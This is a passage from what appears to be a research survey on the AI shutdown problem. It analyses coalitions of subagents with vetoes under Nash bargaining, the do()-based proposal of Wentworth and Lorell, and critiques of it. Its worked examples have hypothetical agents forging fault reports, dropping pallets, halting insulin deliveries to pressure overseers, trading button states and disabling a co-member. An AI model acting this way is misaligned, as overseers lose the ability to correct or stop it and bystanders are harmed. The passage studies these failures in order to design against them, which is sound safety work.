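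Less computing power could make the shutdown member harder to bargain with. Schelling denies that intelligence and skill always help in bargaining. A man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to be believed if his eyes are bloodshot, and nobody can deter an opponent who is not intelligent enough to understand the threat. A simple shutdown member that vetoes every offer below 0.85, and can't follow the argument for giving in, may get 0.85. But it may also approve crane software without realising that the software never halts. Another commenter points out that the balance between the members might fail if one became much smarter than the other, and that each would gain by destroying the other to get rid of its veto.

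The commenter's last suggestion is to choose the members' initial beliefs about each other so that threats don't look worthwhile. In the example, a shutdown member offered 0.4275 doesn't demand the equal-weights solution if it thinks the chance of success is below 20%, and it demands nothing if it thinks the chance is below about 10%. The commenter imagines that more optimistic members would control more of what the agent does, while pessimistic ones would save their vetoes for extreme cases, such as stopping the agent from building the wrong successor.

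Of these fixes, this one comes closest to removing threats while keeping the veto. It can't bring q below 0.375, because a member that expects every threat to fail still prefers 5 to anything less. If the task member would in fact give in to threats, a shutdown member that learns about the task member will eventually stop expecting threats to fail, so the designer must either make the task member stubborn or stop the shutdown member from learning. The commenter warns that such fixed beliefs could also distort the agent's dealings with the outside world. For example, a warehouse agent that is certain no system like its task member ever makes concessions might overpay a supplier whose purchasing software resembles the task member.

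### What the veto guarantees

Even when one member holds out, the veto ensures that no joint action leaves either member expecting less than the default. This is true for every demand and threat described above, as long as both vetoes work reliably and neither member acts outside the negotiation. This protection is also important in Nash's theory. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that a condition of this kind can replace Nash's condition that the parties never pass up an agreement that would be better for both, without changing the solution.

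The guarantee covers expected utility at the time of the agreement. With q at 0.375, the shutdown member expects exactly 5, but in five weeks out of eight it gets 2, which is less than the default would have given it. It agreed to this in exchange for getting more in the other three.

This makes the guarantee weaker as a safety measure than it looks. The shutdown member would veto crane software that never halts if the task member proposed nothing else, but the members can trade. Suppose this software is worth 14 to the task member and 0 to the shutdown member. If the members can draw lots between installing the software and shutting down, the shutdown member accepts any lottery with at least a 0.5 chance of shutdown. The equal-weights Nash solution is to shut down with probability about 0.71 and install the software with probability about 0.29. No mixture that includes ordinary work has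 a higher product of gains. The shutdown member expects about 7.1, well above its default, and the overseers face a 29% chance of cranes they can't stop.

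## When the members agree to get the button pressed

Suppose the coalition can't turn itself off, and only the overseers can press the button. The members can still agree on a chance of shutdown, anywhere from 0.375 to 0.9 in the earlier example. But they can't carry out the agreement by drawing lots, and have to change what the overseers do instead.

### Why the task member consents

The task member doesn't want anyone to press the button, but it may help get the button pressed because otherwise the coalition might do no work.

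The next table uses the same utilities as before. A week of work is worth 10 to the task member and 2 to the shutdown member, a shutdown is worth 0 and 10, and doing nothing is worth 1 and 5. The overseers never press the button while the agent is idle, and the task member dislikes broken stock. The numbers are invented, and the results are derived from the veto rule rather than taken from published work.

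| Plan | Chance of a press | Task member's utility without a press, and with one | Task member expects | Shutdown member expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 1, – | 1 | 5 | Default |
| Honest work | 10% | 10, 0 | 9 | 2.8 | Shutdown member vetoes |
| Forged fault report | 60% | 9, 0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | Both accept |
| One dropped pallet | 70% | 8, −1 | 1.7 | 7.6 | Both accept |
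| Dropped pallets all week | 99% | −8, −8 | −8 | 9.92 | Task member vetoes |

The task member likes honest work best, but the shutdown member does better by vetoing it. The task member must then choose between deadlock, worth 1, and a forged report, worth 3.6. Under Nash's rule with equal weights, the members settle on the forged report, and no lottery over these plans does better.

The members agree to forge reports only if the overseers press the button in between 37.5% and about 89% of the weeks in which they see a forged report. Below that range, the shutdown member prefers its veto, and above it, the task member prefers deadlock.

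The result changes if the default is the one from the previous section, repeating the last routine both members approved, which is worth 8 to the task member and 2 to the shutdown member. Both members then prefer honest work to the default, the task member vetoes the forged report, and the Nash solution is honest work every week. So in this example the members deceive the overseers only because the shutdown member does so well under the "do nothing" default.

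### What unanimity filters out

A single agent that valued shutdown highly enough would drop pallets all week, as an earlier section showed. The coalition doesn't, because the task member would rather do nothing. An advantage of the design is that the coalition rejects any provocation that leaves the task member expecting less than its default, however much the shutdown member wants it.

The filter measures harm only by how much it lowers the task member's score. One dropped pallet lowers it little, so the filter allows it. Neither member's score depends on whether the pallet lands on an empty floor or on an overseer's foot, unless an injury delays the parcels. The overseers have no vote, and Nash's condition that the parties never pass up an agreement better for both protects only the parties to the bargain.

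Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this gap in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, writing that if the agent's actions happen to kill the human operators as a side effect, "it doesn't particularly care". One reader of the proposal thinks all the members could easily prefer killing humans quickly, even if the humans had no effect on the button. A unanimous vote would then approve the killing.

Better fraud detection can make things worse. Suppose the overseers check fault reports, so that a forged report gets the button pressed only 20% of the time. The shutdown member then expects 3.6 from forgery and vetoes it. The dropped pallet, which the overseers can verify by looking out of the window, is the only plan in the table that both members still accept on its own.

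Lotteries also weaken the filter, as they did for the crane software that never halts. Suppose the task member didn't mind broken stock and valued a week of dropped pallets at 0, the same as a shutdown. It would still veto a plan that was certain to drop pallets all week, since doing nothing is worth 1. But it would accept a binding lottery with a 40% chance of honest work and a 60% chance of dropping pallets all week. This lottery is worth 3.6 to the task member, the same as the forged report, and about 7.1 to the shutdown member, which is more than the forged report is worth to it.

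### Nash bargaining and the incentive to manipulate

In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, A.H. reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A.H. starts from the three-step model of Soares and colleagues and scales both members' utilities to run from 0 to 1. The task member's utility depends only on the agent's two actions. The shutdown member has a compliance goal, so its utility is high if the agent shuts down after a press, 0 if the agent carries on after a press, and k if nobody presses. The coalition chooses the actions with the highest expected value of U_N × U_S, the product of the two members' utilities.

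This rule does make the agent shut down when the button is pressed, however much work it could have done, because carrying on would multiply the task member's utility by 0. This works only if shutdown is worth more than 0 to the task member, since otherwise the product is 0 whether the agent shuts down or carries on. A.H. makes this assumption reluctantly, because designers would rather not place conditions on U_N.

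The trouble comes in the first step because the coalition, like the single agents in earlier sections, has a reason to cause or prevent a press unless it happens to value a press and no press equally. Adjusting the utilities to make the two outcomes equally valuable brings back utility indifference and its problems.

Suppose that a week is worth 0.9 to the task member if nobody presses and 0.6 if the agent shuts down. The shutdown member gets 1 if the agent obeys a press, and k is 0.5. Manipulation costs the task member 0.05 in either case and raises the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9. (These numbers are invented; A.H. gives only the general argument.)

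honest work: 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.465

manipulation: 0.9 × 0.55 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.5375

The coalition manipulates the overseers. A.H. also derives how much an action must raise the chance of a press to be worth its cost. Write p for the chance of a press after honest work, v_p and v_u for the product with and without a press, and c_p and c_u for what manipulation takes off each. The rise has to be greater than

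[p × c_p + (1 − p) × c_u] / (v_p − v_u + c_u − c_p)

With these numbers, that is 0.0275 / 0.125, or 0.22. The manipulation in the example raises the chance by 0.8, which is more than enough to make it worthwhile.

The coalition gains from this manipulation if k is below 0.6. At two thirds, the coalition values a press and no press equally. If k is 1, honest work scores 0.87 and manipulation only 0.58, so the coalition has an incentive to prevent a press instead. That wouldn't be worth giving up 0.05 of the task member's utility, because a 10% chance of a press lowers the expected product by only 0.03. But if the overseers were 90% likely to press, giving up 0.05 to reduce that chance to 10% would raise the expected product from 0.63 to 0.82.

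### The product of expectations

Nash's own rule is slightly different. It multiplies the members' expected utilities, whereas A.H. multiplies the utilities in each outcome and then averages the products. A.H. also cites Scott Garrabrant's description of the Nash solution as an arithmetic average over outcomes and a geometric average over utility functions, which fits Nash's version. The calculations below are derivations, not published results.

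| First action | Task member expects | Shutdown member expects | Expected product | Product of expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.465 | 0.4785 |
| Manipulation | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.5375 | 0.551 |

A.H.'s result holds in this case. Manipulation scores 0.0725 higher than honest work under both rules, but only because the chances of 10% and 90% are symmetric around 50%. If manipulation raised the chance of a press only to 30%, the expected product would be 0.4625, just below honest work, while the product of expectations would be 0.494, above the 0.4785 for honest work. A coalition that followed Nash's actual rule, the product of expectations, would then manipulate, and one that maximized the expected product would not.

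A.H. wonders whether Nash bargaining fails because it lets the coalition be represented as a single agent maximising one utility function, and whether another solution, such as Kalai–Smorodinsky, might do better. The first suggestion looks doubtful, because the coalition in the example manipulates without being such an agent. It maximises the product of expectations by manipulating with a probability of about 0.81 and working honestly otherwise. An agent that maximised one expected utility would never strictly prefer this mixture to both certain manipulation and certain honest work. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't remove the problem here either, since under it the coalition still manipulates with a probability of about 0.56.

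A.H. suspects that a rule giving the task member more weight has similar problems, but doesn't work it out. With nine tenths of the weight on the task member, the coalition prefers honest work to this manipulation. But it then has a small incentive to prevent presses altogether, and would give up about 0.02 of the task member's utility to do so.

Both rules, as applied so far, also leave out the disagreement point, which here is doing nothing. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0.1 to the task member, and that the overseers press the button 10% of the time even when the agent is idle. Doing nothing is then worth 0.55 to the shutdown member, the same as honest work. Honest work therefore gives the shutdown member no gain over a veto, so its product of gains is 0, compared with 0.192 for manipulation. The weights can't protect the overseers while doing nothing is worth this much to the shutdown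 member. Even with nine tenths of the weight, the task member has to accept manipulation about 27% of the time under Nash's rule.

A.H. uses the argument to indicate problems that arise in fleshing out Wentworth and Lorell's idea, not to refute it. Wentworth replied that the model lacks the do() operation, which he credits with removing the incentive to manipulate the button.

### Trades over button states

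The members may manipulate the button without changing the overall chance of a press. In the first section, the coalition left the button alone because its members made no deals. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a deal in which the coalition turns some poor weeks into weeks with a press, and some weeks with a press into good weeks without one.

For example, suppose that out of 100 weeks at the warehouse, 30 would be poor, 50 would be good and 20 would end in a press. In 10 of those 20 weeks, business would have been good if nobody had pressed. The members sign a contract to cause a press in 11 of the poor weeks and to prevent one in those 10. The warehouse now has 19 poor weeks, 60 good weeks and 21 with a press. The task member has 10 more good weeks and 11 fewer poor ones, and the shutdown member has one more press.

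The coalition has manipulated the overseers in 21 weeks, but the number of presses has barely changed. One commenter on the post asks why this is bad if the probability of a press stays the same. The reply is that people want to choose when the button gets pressed. Causing presses they don't want and preventing presses they do want are both bad, and the two don't cancel out. The ten presses that the coalition prevented in the warehouse might have been responses to a faulty crane.

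*Why Not Subagents?* shows how members can arrange such a trade without knowing which opportunities will arise. When they sign, they draw random numbers to decide whether each member gives up its veto over a particular kind of swap. They set the probabilities so that swaps into and out of the middle state balance on average. In the pizza example, the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same while some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. In the warehouse example, weeks with a press correspond to anchovy pizzas.

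Wentworth and Lorell argue that members with incomplete joint preferences will keep signing such contracts until the group behaves like a single utility maximiser. If so, the coalition ends up with the incentives that A.H. describes and loses the incomplete preferences that made the design attractive. The argument depends on the members agreeing about how often each opportunity will arise. If they disagree, they might find no contract that both like, although they could bet with each other instead. Wentworth and Lorell present the case as intuitive and leave a rigorous version to others.

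These trades are hard to detect from the outside. Another commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagines an AI that makes money for its owner and persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. It could be doing its job, or it could be bribing its owner not to turn it off. Someone replied that one could look inside the AI to see whether it counted the lower chance of a press as an advantage, a drawback or a neutral side effect. But they had to add another category for trades, because a balanced trade doesn't lower the overall chance. A coalition may be easier to inspect for such trades than most agents, because its members need some way to record and enforce their contracts, which the overseers could read.

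Thornley doubts that such trades would undermine his own proposal. He thinks they can create a preference where an agent has none, but can't reverse one it already has. His agent already prefers to leave the button alone when blocking it means giving something up, as in the paperclip example. He describes this as new thinking and isn't yet confident in it. Even if he is right, the argument doesn't easily apply to a coalition with a shutdown member. That member wants the button pressed for its own sake, and the task member may think ten extra good weeks are worth what it takes to arrange them.

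Similarly, *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that separate agents that are each corrigible alone can become incorrigible as a group once they respond to one another strategically. A designer therefore can't establish that a coalition is safe by checking its members one at a time.

### A veto that stops medicine deliveries

The forged report, the dropped pallet and the trades all need the task member's consent. If stopping work harms people, the shutdown member may be able to get the button pressed without that consent. The following case is a derivation, not a published result.

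Suppose the coalition runs medicine deliveries for a group of hospitals. If its members disagree, it takes its default action, which is to do nothing, and no medicine is delivered. If the overseers press the button, the agent shuts down and human dispatchers take over. The shutdown member's goal is for the button to be pressed, so a week with a press is worth 1 to it and any other week is worth 0.

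The overseers press the button in 10% of ordinary weeks. When deliveries stop, they press it 80% of the time, because pressing it is the quickest way to get the vans moving. Ordinary work is therefore worth 0.1 to the shutdown member and a veto is worth 0.8, so it vetoes the deliveries. In general, it vetoes them whenever a stoppage makes a press more likely than ordinary work does.

The agent can report truthfully that its members failed to agree and that it is taking the default action its designers chose. It doesn't have to make a demand, since the overseers can see for themselves that pressing the button would end the stoppage. The effect is still a form of hostage-taking, because patients go without insulin until somebody presses the button.

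Making the default less attractive to the shutdown member, as the previous section suggested, doesn't work here. Idleness itself is already worth 0 to this member, and the veto is worth 0.8 only because of how people respond to it.

The case depends on four conditions:

1. The shutdown member has a real veto, which nobody can override.
2. The default action harms people outside the agent.
3. The overseers respond to that harm by pressing the button.
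4. The other members have no cheaper concession to offer.

Weakening the veto reduces the harm but doesn't remove the incentive to use it. If the veto works half the time, using it is worth 0.45 to the shutdown member, still well above 0.1, so the member keeps vetoing, but the deliveries stop half as often.

The second condition is more likely to be met as people rely more on the agent. Doing nothing is a tolerable default in a parcel warehouse but not in a hospital supply chain. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that people may be unable to shut down an AI built into power grids, communication networks or the financial system without enormous harm to society. It quotes a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

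Conitzer fears that people will come to depend on an AI that later finds a way to be shut down. The harm would then come after the AI had got what it wanted. In the delivery case, the harm comes first, and the shutdown member uses it to get what it wants. Conitzer suggests that people might go back to earlier, less capable AIs if the damage from the shutdown isn't too immediate. Such a backup would protect patients from a stoppage only if it could start before the hospitals ran out of insulin.

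A backup that starts only after a press, by contrast, gives the overseers a reason to press. If no dispatchers were available, a press wouldn't get any insulin to the hospitals, so the veto would put less pressure on the overseers. It would probably be safest for the dispatchers to take over as soon as deliveries stop, whether or not anyone has pressed. The overseers could also refuse to press during a stoppage, but patients would suffer in the meantime, which is the same dilemma the overseers faced with the falling pallets.

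The fourth condition often fails, but its failure doesn't always help the overseers. Suppose the task member gets 10 from a full week of deliveries and 0 from a week in which deliveries stop. The members could agree to keep delivering medicine to the hospitals until the button is pressed, and to send the overseers a forged fault report that leads to a press 85% of the time. If the week is worth 9 to the task member when the forgery fails, the plan is worth 1.35 to it and 0.85 to the shutdown member, and both do better than they would after a veto.

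Everyone would be better off if the overseers honestly promised to press the button every Friday after the last van returns and restart the agent on Monday. This is a version of Conitzer's suggestion that people promise an AI its shutdown in return for reasonable work. The shutdown member would get its press, and the task member would get a full week of deliveries. The overseers would have to make the promise before any stoppage, since a promise made in response to one would reward the veto. They would also have to keep it in weeks when they would rather leave the agent running.

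A stoppage is not necessarily blackmail. The vans would also stop if the shutdown member vetoed new delivery software because nobody could halt it, which is what the veto is for. A record of the plans each member rejected would help the overseers tell the cases apart. If the shutdown member has rejected the same routine deliveries that it approved last month, it is probably trying to get the button pressed.

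A ban on causing button presses wouldn't separate the two cases, because either can lead to a press. Without the ban, neither would count as a failure. Thorstad drops the ban and requires only that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests in the relevant circumstances. A coalition that stopped the insulin to get its button pressed would meet that requirement.

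## Members that treat the button as beyond their influence

The coalition in the last section forged reports because its members knew that a forged report makes a press more likely. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, published in January 2024, takes that knowledge out of their planning. The members keep their vetoes, but each plans as though something outside the world will fix the position of the button, whatever the agent or the overseers do:

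task member: maximise E[U_N | do(button = unpressed), observations]

shutdown member: maximise E[U_S | do(button = pressed), observations]

Wentworth and Lorell aim to overcome the obstacles that Soares and colleagues met in the three-step model. They do not claim to solve the whole shutdown problem, and their argument is informal.

### Setting the button and observing it

In this diagram, each arrow means that one thing affects the next:

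crane fault → overseers' decision → button → signal to the agent → what the agent does on Monday

Suppose a crane develops a fault in 10% of weeks. The overseers press the button in 90% of weeks with a fault and 5% of weeks without one. Someone who learns that the button was pressed should put the chance of a fault at two thirds, or at about 1% if they learn that it wasn't. This is ordinary conditioning, in which the state of the button is evidence about whatever led to it.

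The do() operation deletes the arrow into the button and keeps the rest. In the altered diagram the chance of a fault is 10% in both cases, because the button is no longer evidence about the cranes. What the agent does on Monday still depends on the button. But nothing the agent does this week can affect the button, so a member that plans with this diagram finds no way to influence it.

One commenter on the proposal objects that a corrigible agent shouldn't have to act on false beliefs, since this makes it less capable. Another asks how a member can keep working in a world that contradicts its assumption, as the task member must once it sees the button pressed. The person replying to the second commenter answers that the members only act as though the altered diagram were true, because do() is part of how they plan, but admits that this is not yet a complete answer.

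### The bet on the button

Wentworth and Lorell's first claim is that the members bet all their influence on whether the button is pressed. Each member gives up control only in a case it treats as impossible, so the task member agrees to follow U_S on Monday if the button is pressed, and the shutdown member agrees to follow U_N if it isn't.

The bet depends on the do() operation. Suppose each member values a Monday under its own control at 10, one under the other's control at 0, and a shared one at 6. The overseers press the button in one week out of ten. If the members planned with accurate probabilities, the task member would expect 9 from the bet and sign it, but the shutdown member would expect 1 and refuse. With do(), both expect 10 and sign, so on Monday the agent does what designers want, serving U_S after a press and U_N otherwise.

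A commenter asks whether a probability of 99.99% would work in place of certainty. It probably would, as long as no action could change that probability. The task member would then give up a little in a case it considered 0.01% likely, and it would refuse only if that case mattered to it about ten thousand times as much as the other case.

### The default as a floor

The second claim is that the agent's first action must be at least as good as the default for both members. The veto already implies this, but do() makes the shutdown member judge every plan as if the button will be pressed. It therefore cares whether the cranes can be stopped even in weeks when the overseers are unlikely to press the button.

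Utility indifference failed on this point because its correction term cancelled the loss in U_S from crane software that never halts. The shutdown member expects the full loss, so it vetoes the software.

The comments link the proposal to Taylor's causal indifference, which gives fixed weights to worlds where the button is pressed and worlds where it isn't. Someone replying in the thread expects the coalition's effective probability of a press to mostly reflect the members' bargaining power. If the coalition added up its members' expected utilities, with 90% of the weight on the task member, it would plan exactly like a causally indifferent agent that put the chance of a press at 10%.

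The veto can block a choice that causal indifference allows. In the earlier example, the causally indifferent agent chose the software that never halts when a failure to halt had a value of 9.5 under U_S. The shutdown member would veto that software if it expected doing nothing this week to yield more than 9.5 after a press.

### No reason to move the button

The third claim is that the agent will not try to manipulate the button, because neither member's plans include any way to affect it. The next table applies this claim to the plans from the last section, where the members settled on the forged report. Its results are unpublished derivations.

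| Plan | Actual chance of a press | Task member expects, button set to unpressed | Shutdown member expects, button set to pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 1 | 10 |
| Honest work | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Forged fault report | 60% | 9 | 10 |
| One dropped pallet | 70% | 8 | 10 |
| Dropped pallets all week | 99% | −8 | 10 |

The shutdown member no longer has a reason to veto honest work, which is the task member's first choice. Neither member takes into account the actual chance that the button will be pressed.

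The same change answers the argument in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*. A.H. says there that they don't fully understand the counterfactual part of the proposal, which Wentworth found missing from the model. With the earlier numbers, the task member now expects 0.9 from honest work and 0.85 from manipulation, while the shutdown member expects 1 from both. Honest work has the higher product, however much manipulation would change the probability of a press. The value k that the shutdown member gives to a week without a press no longer affects the result, because that member never plans for such a week.

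Treating the button as beyond their influence also keeps the members from making the trade in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, in which they caused a press in some poor weeks and prevented one in some good weeks. The task member plans as if the button will never be pressed, and the shutdown member plans as if it will be pressed regardless, so both would see the trade as a waste of effort.

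A commenter asks how the proposal relates to Thornley's. The person replying says that Thornley's work prompted the idea of using subagents, but that they never understood its properties clearly enough to compare the two. The proposals are at least similar. Thornley's neutral agent ignores the probabilities of different trajectory lengths and compares its options separately for each length. The coalition gives each state of the button to a different member, which compares the options for that state alone.

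The last column of the table also shows a limit of this approach: the members have no desire to avoid influencing the button, even though they don't want to influence it. The shutdown member doesn't mind the forged report, and the task member rejects it only because it means slightly fewer parcels. If forging a report happened to bring in more parcels, say by getting the cranes serviced sooner, both members would approve it and the overseers would press the button more often.

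### The paperclip lottery

Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in the third claim, and a commenter challenges it with a lottery example. Someone has entered an AI in a lottery, and winning would give it a large number of paperclips but also make it harder to shut down. The commenter thinks both members would agree in advance to keep the button unpressed if the AI wins.

The commenter reduces the story to three equally likely scenarios:

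- A: the button is pressed, and both members get 0.
- B: the button is unpressed, and both members get 0.
- C: the AI wins control of the button. The task member gets 6 and the shutdown member gets −6.

The members' only decision is whether to press the button in scenario C. Suppose first that they use ordinary conditioning. If they plan to press, the task member looks only at B and expects 0, while the shutdown member averages A and C and expects −3. If they plan not to press, the task member averages B and C and expects 3, while the shutdown member looks only at A and expects 0. Both expect 3 more if they agree to leave the button unpressed, though the plan doesn't change anyone's payoff in any scenario. This is managing the news, the fault described in an earlier section.

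With do(), each member keeps all three scenarios and sets the button in every one. The right-hand columns below are derived from the commenter's numbers.

| Plan for scenario C | Task member, conditioning | Shutdown member, conditioning | Task member, do() | Shutdown member, do() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Don't press | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The plan now makes no difference to either member. According to the reply in the thread, each member would act as though scenario C gave no control over the button. The commenter agrees that the example assumed ordinary conditioning.

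Another reply concedes that do() probably brings the usual weaknesses of causal decision theory, in which an agent chooses actions by what they cause. The theory works poorly when somebody has already predicted the agent's choice. Overseers might create such a case by pressing a simulated button on a simulated copy of the warehouse agent and using the result to decide whether to press the real one. The reply suggests applying do() to every simulated instance of the button at once.

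### Bets with outsiders

The members' assumptions make them easy to exploit. In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the user jessicata points out that the agent will bet heavily that the button's state is independent of whether a human presses it. Another agent that knows the two are linked could win money from it.

For example, suppose a trader sells a ticket that pays $1 if the button goes down with nobody pressing it or stays up when somebody does. The ticket is worthless. But the overseers press the button in only 10% of weeks, so the shutdown member, which plans as if the button will go down regardless, values the ticket at 90 cents. The task member values it at 10 cents. The trader can sell the coalition a ticket for 9 cents every week, and neither member will object.

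Losing 9 cents a week is tolerable. Someone replied to jessicata that such losses aren't necessarily a fatal flaw, since people should expect corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways. Wentworth and Lorell themselves raise the more serious worry that bets with outside agents might give their agent an incentive to manipulate the button.

A simple sale could have the same effect, although this example is not in the literature. Suppose a rival firm wants the warehouse closed for a week. It offers the coalition an order for one extra parcel in return for passing a false fault report to the control room. The task member accepts because it sees an extra parcel and no risk, since it plans as if no press can follow. The shutdown member also accepts, because it plans as if the press will come anyway. The rival gets a probable shutdown in exchange for one parcel order, and the coalition doesn't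 ask for more because neither member considers how the report affects the button.

The person who replied to jessicata would first try adding the trader described earlier, a third member that cares only about making money and uses the unaltered diagram. The trader would take the other side of foolish bets and bring the coalition's probabilities back to normal. It isn't clear whether adding it would create a new incentive to influence the button, and the person who suggested it has no good argument either way. Much probably depends on what the trader can do. Its diagram still has an arrow into the button, so if it held more bets on one state than on the other, it would gain from moving the button, and a vote on the first action would let it do so.

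### Before and after the button

Another commenter suspects that the members will tamper with the signal the agent uses to detect a press, since they are certain about the button but not about the signal. The reply is that they would only make the signal more accurate, because each member acts as though the button will be in its favour and so loses if the agent misreads the button.

Either member alone might accept a less accurate signal. A wire that always signaled "unpressed" would suit the task member, but the shutdown member would veto it because it expects a press and needs the agent to notice. The two can agree only on changes that make the agent no more likely to miss a press or to register a false one. This improves on the agent with utility indifference, which wouldn't spend a minute reattaching a loose wire, because the shutdown member would want the wire reattached immediately.

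The members care about what comes after the button in the diagram, but do() cuts the button off from everything before it. The commenter who proposed the lottery concludes that they therefore have no reason to preserve the overseers' access to the button or their ability to judge when to press it. The members have staked everything on a button they expect to move by itself, so they want to observe it closely. They would be happy to have it in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors, with no humans nearby who could cut a wire or stand between the button and a camera.

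According to another answer in the thread, the shutdown member would not veto removing the button. The hope is that the task member won't bother to remove it, since it plans as if nobody will press it. The task member might leave a button on the control room wall alone, but this is less likely if the wall has to come down to make room for another conveyor.

Wentworth and Lorell say they are not trying to make the agent maintain the button or protect the overseers. As the diagram shows, these goals would be hard to add because a member that valued the overseers' ability to press would need the arrow that do() removes. They also leave open how to make the members agree on what counts as a press, and how to keep that meaning fixed while the members learn more about the world.

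A designer could have do() set the signal instead of the button, but this would only change what the agent neglects. The commenter who raised the problem of the signal imagines that the members would then agree to copy the agent to other computers without the part that transmits the signal, since they expect the signal to arrive anyway. The button would have no effect on the copies. According to the reply, copying under the original proposal is "a feature, not a bug", because the copies would also respect the button.

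### More than one chance to press

The basic proposal covers a single opportunity to press the button. One commenter describes how the members might exploit this by building a successor that checks the button once, then serves U_S forever if it was pressed and U_N forever if it wasn't. Each member expects to win, so neither vetoes the plan. If nobody presses the button in that first round, the successor pursues parcels from then on and will eventually have a reason to destroy the button. A reply points out that the two-member model has only two steps and was meant to make the agent corrigible only for that one opportunity.

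For an agent that runs for longer, Wentworth and Lorell suggest one member for each time at which the button could first be pressed, plus one for the case where it is never pressed. If the button could be pressed once a week for a year, the warehouse agent would have 53 members. The member for week 30 plans as though the button will first be pressed that week. It would get a poor shutdown from a successor that stops checking the button after the first week, so it would veto that successor.

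The time of the press can make a member short-sighted. A commenter gives an example with two actions whose utilities in successive steps, if there is no shutdown, are:

default: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, …

invest: −1, 10, 10, 10, 10, …

Designers would want the agent to invest if its goals are roughly right and an early shutdown is unlikely. But the shutdown member is sure that shutdown comes at the second step, so it compares −1 followed by shutdown with 0 followed by shutdown and vetoes the investment.

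The reply is that the two members have different utility functions, so a loss of 1 to the task member may be no loss to the shutdown member. This holds if U_S depends only on how well the shutdown goes. Suppose the investment is a conveyor that takes a week to install. The lost parcels don't lower the shutdown member's utility, but it might veto the plan if a half-built conveyor were dangerous to leave standing.

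The objection returns if the designer also counts work done before a press in U_S. A member that expected shutdown one step later would then calculate a total of 9 and approve, but one veto stops the plan. The other members would struggle to compensate the objector. They could offer it whatever it wants after its press at little loss to themselves, since they treat that press as impossible, but the bet on the button has already given it that.

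The same commenter objects more generally that every member must be badly mistaken about the chance of shutdown at each step, which could distort its other beliefs. The reply accepts this. Another comment suggests that if the button can be pressed at any instant, so that there is a continuum of members, the guarantee against manipulation would probably be lost unless each member believed that the button could be pressed only at its own moment.

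### Holdout after the shutdown member has its press

A member that already expects a press has no reason to give anything up to cause one. This removes the worst case from the last section, in which the shutdown member vetoed insulin deliveries to get the button pressed. With do(), that member expects a press whether or not the vans run, so it gains nothing from how the overseers respond to patients in danger.

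The do() operator doesn't affect the veto, and the members still have to agree on what to do before Monday. The argument below is derived from the veto rule and Nash's rule. Neither Wentworth and Lorell nor their commenters work it out.

The first case is a shutdown member with the off goal, in a coalition that can turn itself off. In the earlier example, this week was worth 2 to the member if the agent worked, 10 if it shut down and 5 if it did nothing, and the Nash solution with equal weights was a 63.75% chance of shutdown. With do(), the member also expects the agent to be off from Monday onwards. If that is worth 40 to it, the three values become 42, 50 and 45. Its gains over the default of doing nothing are the same, so the chance of shutdown is still 63.75%, and the member holds up this week's work even though it expects to get everything it wants next week.

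A member with a compliance goal wants the shutdown after the press to go well, and doesn't care whether the agent is idle this week. The example of plans for new crane software in the first section illustrates what it can demand. Doing nothing was worth 2 to the shutdown member. With nine tenths of the weight on the task member, the two settled on software with one emergency stop, worth 8 to the task member and 4 to the shutdown member. If the shutdown member instead threatens to veto everything except the slower software, it gets 7 if the threat works and 2 if it fails, so the threat is worthwhile if it has more than a 40% chance of success.

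It could also demand that the agent dismantle everything except one conveyor, which is worth 9 to it. That threat needs a chance of only about 29%. If the task member gave in, its utility would fall from 8 to 1, and the warehouse would spend the week preparing for a button press, though the overseers press the button only one week in ten.

With do(), the shutdown member can no longer use a stoppage to put pressure on the overseers. It can only pressure the task member for concessions about how ready the agent is to stop. This is much better for the overseers, who are spared forged reports and falling pallets, but it may make no difference to the patients. If the default is still to deliver no insulin, they go without it for as long as the members disagree about crane software, and a race to commit first could prolong the disagreement.

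The bet on the button also gives each member a new way to pressure the other, by withholding its agreement to the bet. The shutdown member could refuse to sign until the task member makes concessions. In the earlier example, they would then share Monday and each get 6 instead of 10, so both would lose the same amount.

Even without threats, the agent must give up a lot to satisfy a shutdown member that is certain the button will be pressed, because that member values preparation as if the agent will need it every week. The designer can use the bargaining weights to reduce what the member gets, but not below what its veto secures. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem have generally imposed a high safety tax on performance, and one commenter expects a high tax simply from having two members negotiate. No one has measured this tax for this design.

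The argument also assumes that the members stay within the negotiation, but the do() operation gives them no reason to. If the task member could disable the shutdown member, it would be free of the veto this week and would expect to lose nothing on Monday. If the button were then actually pressed, the shutdown member would be unable to take over.

### Holtman's correction for a single agent

A commenter asks Wentworth and Lorell why they started again when someone had already solved the problem in 2019. The commenter is referring to the first version of Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), which improves on utility indifference for an agent with no internal members.

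Holtman simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. A petrol car earns the agent 2 before the overseers press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. If the agent does not lobby the overseers, they press the button after the sixth step. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining effort to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect.

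Holtman's correction applies once, when the button is pressed. It gives the agent the value it would have expected under the old reward and subtracts the value it expects under the new one. In the simulations, the corrected agent never lobbies, even when each act of lobbying could move the press by five steps. It builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for the rest.

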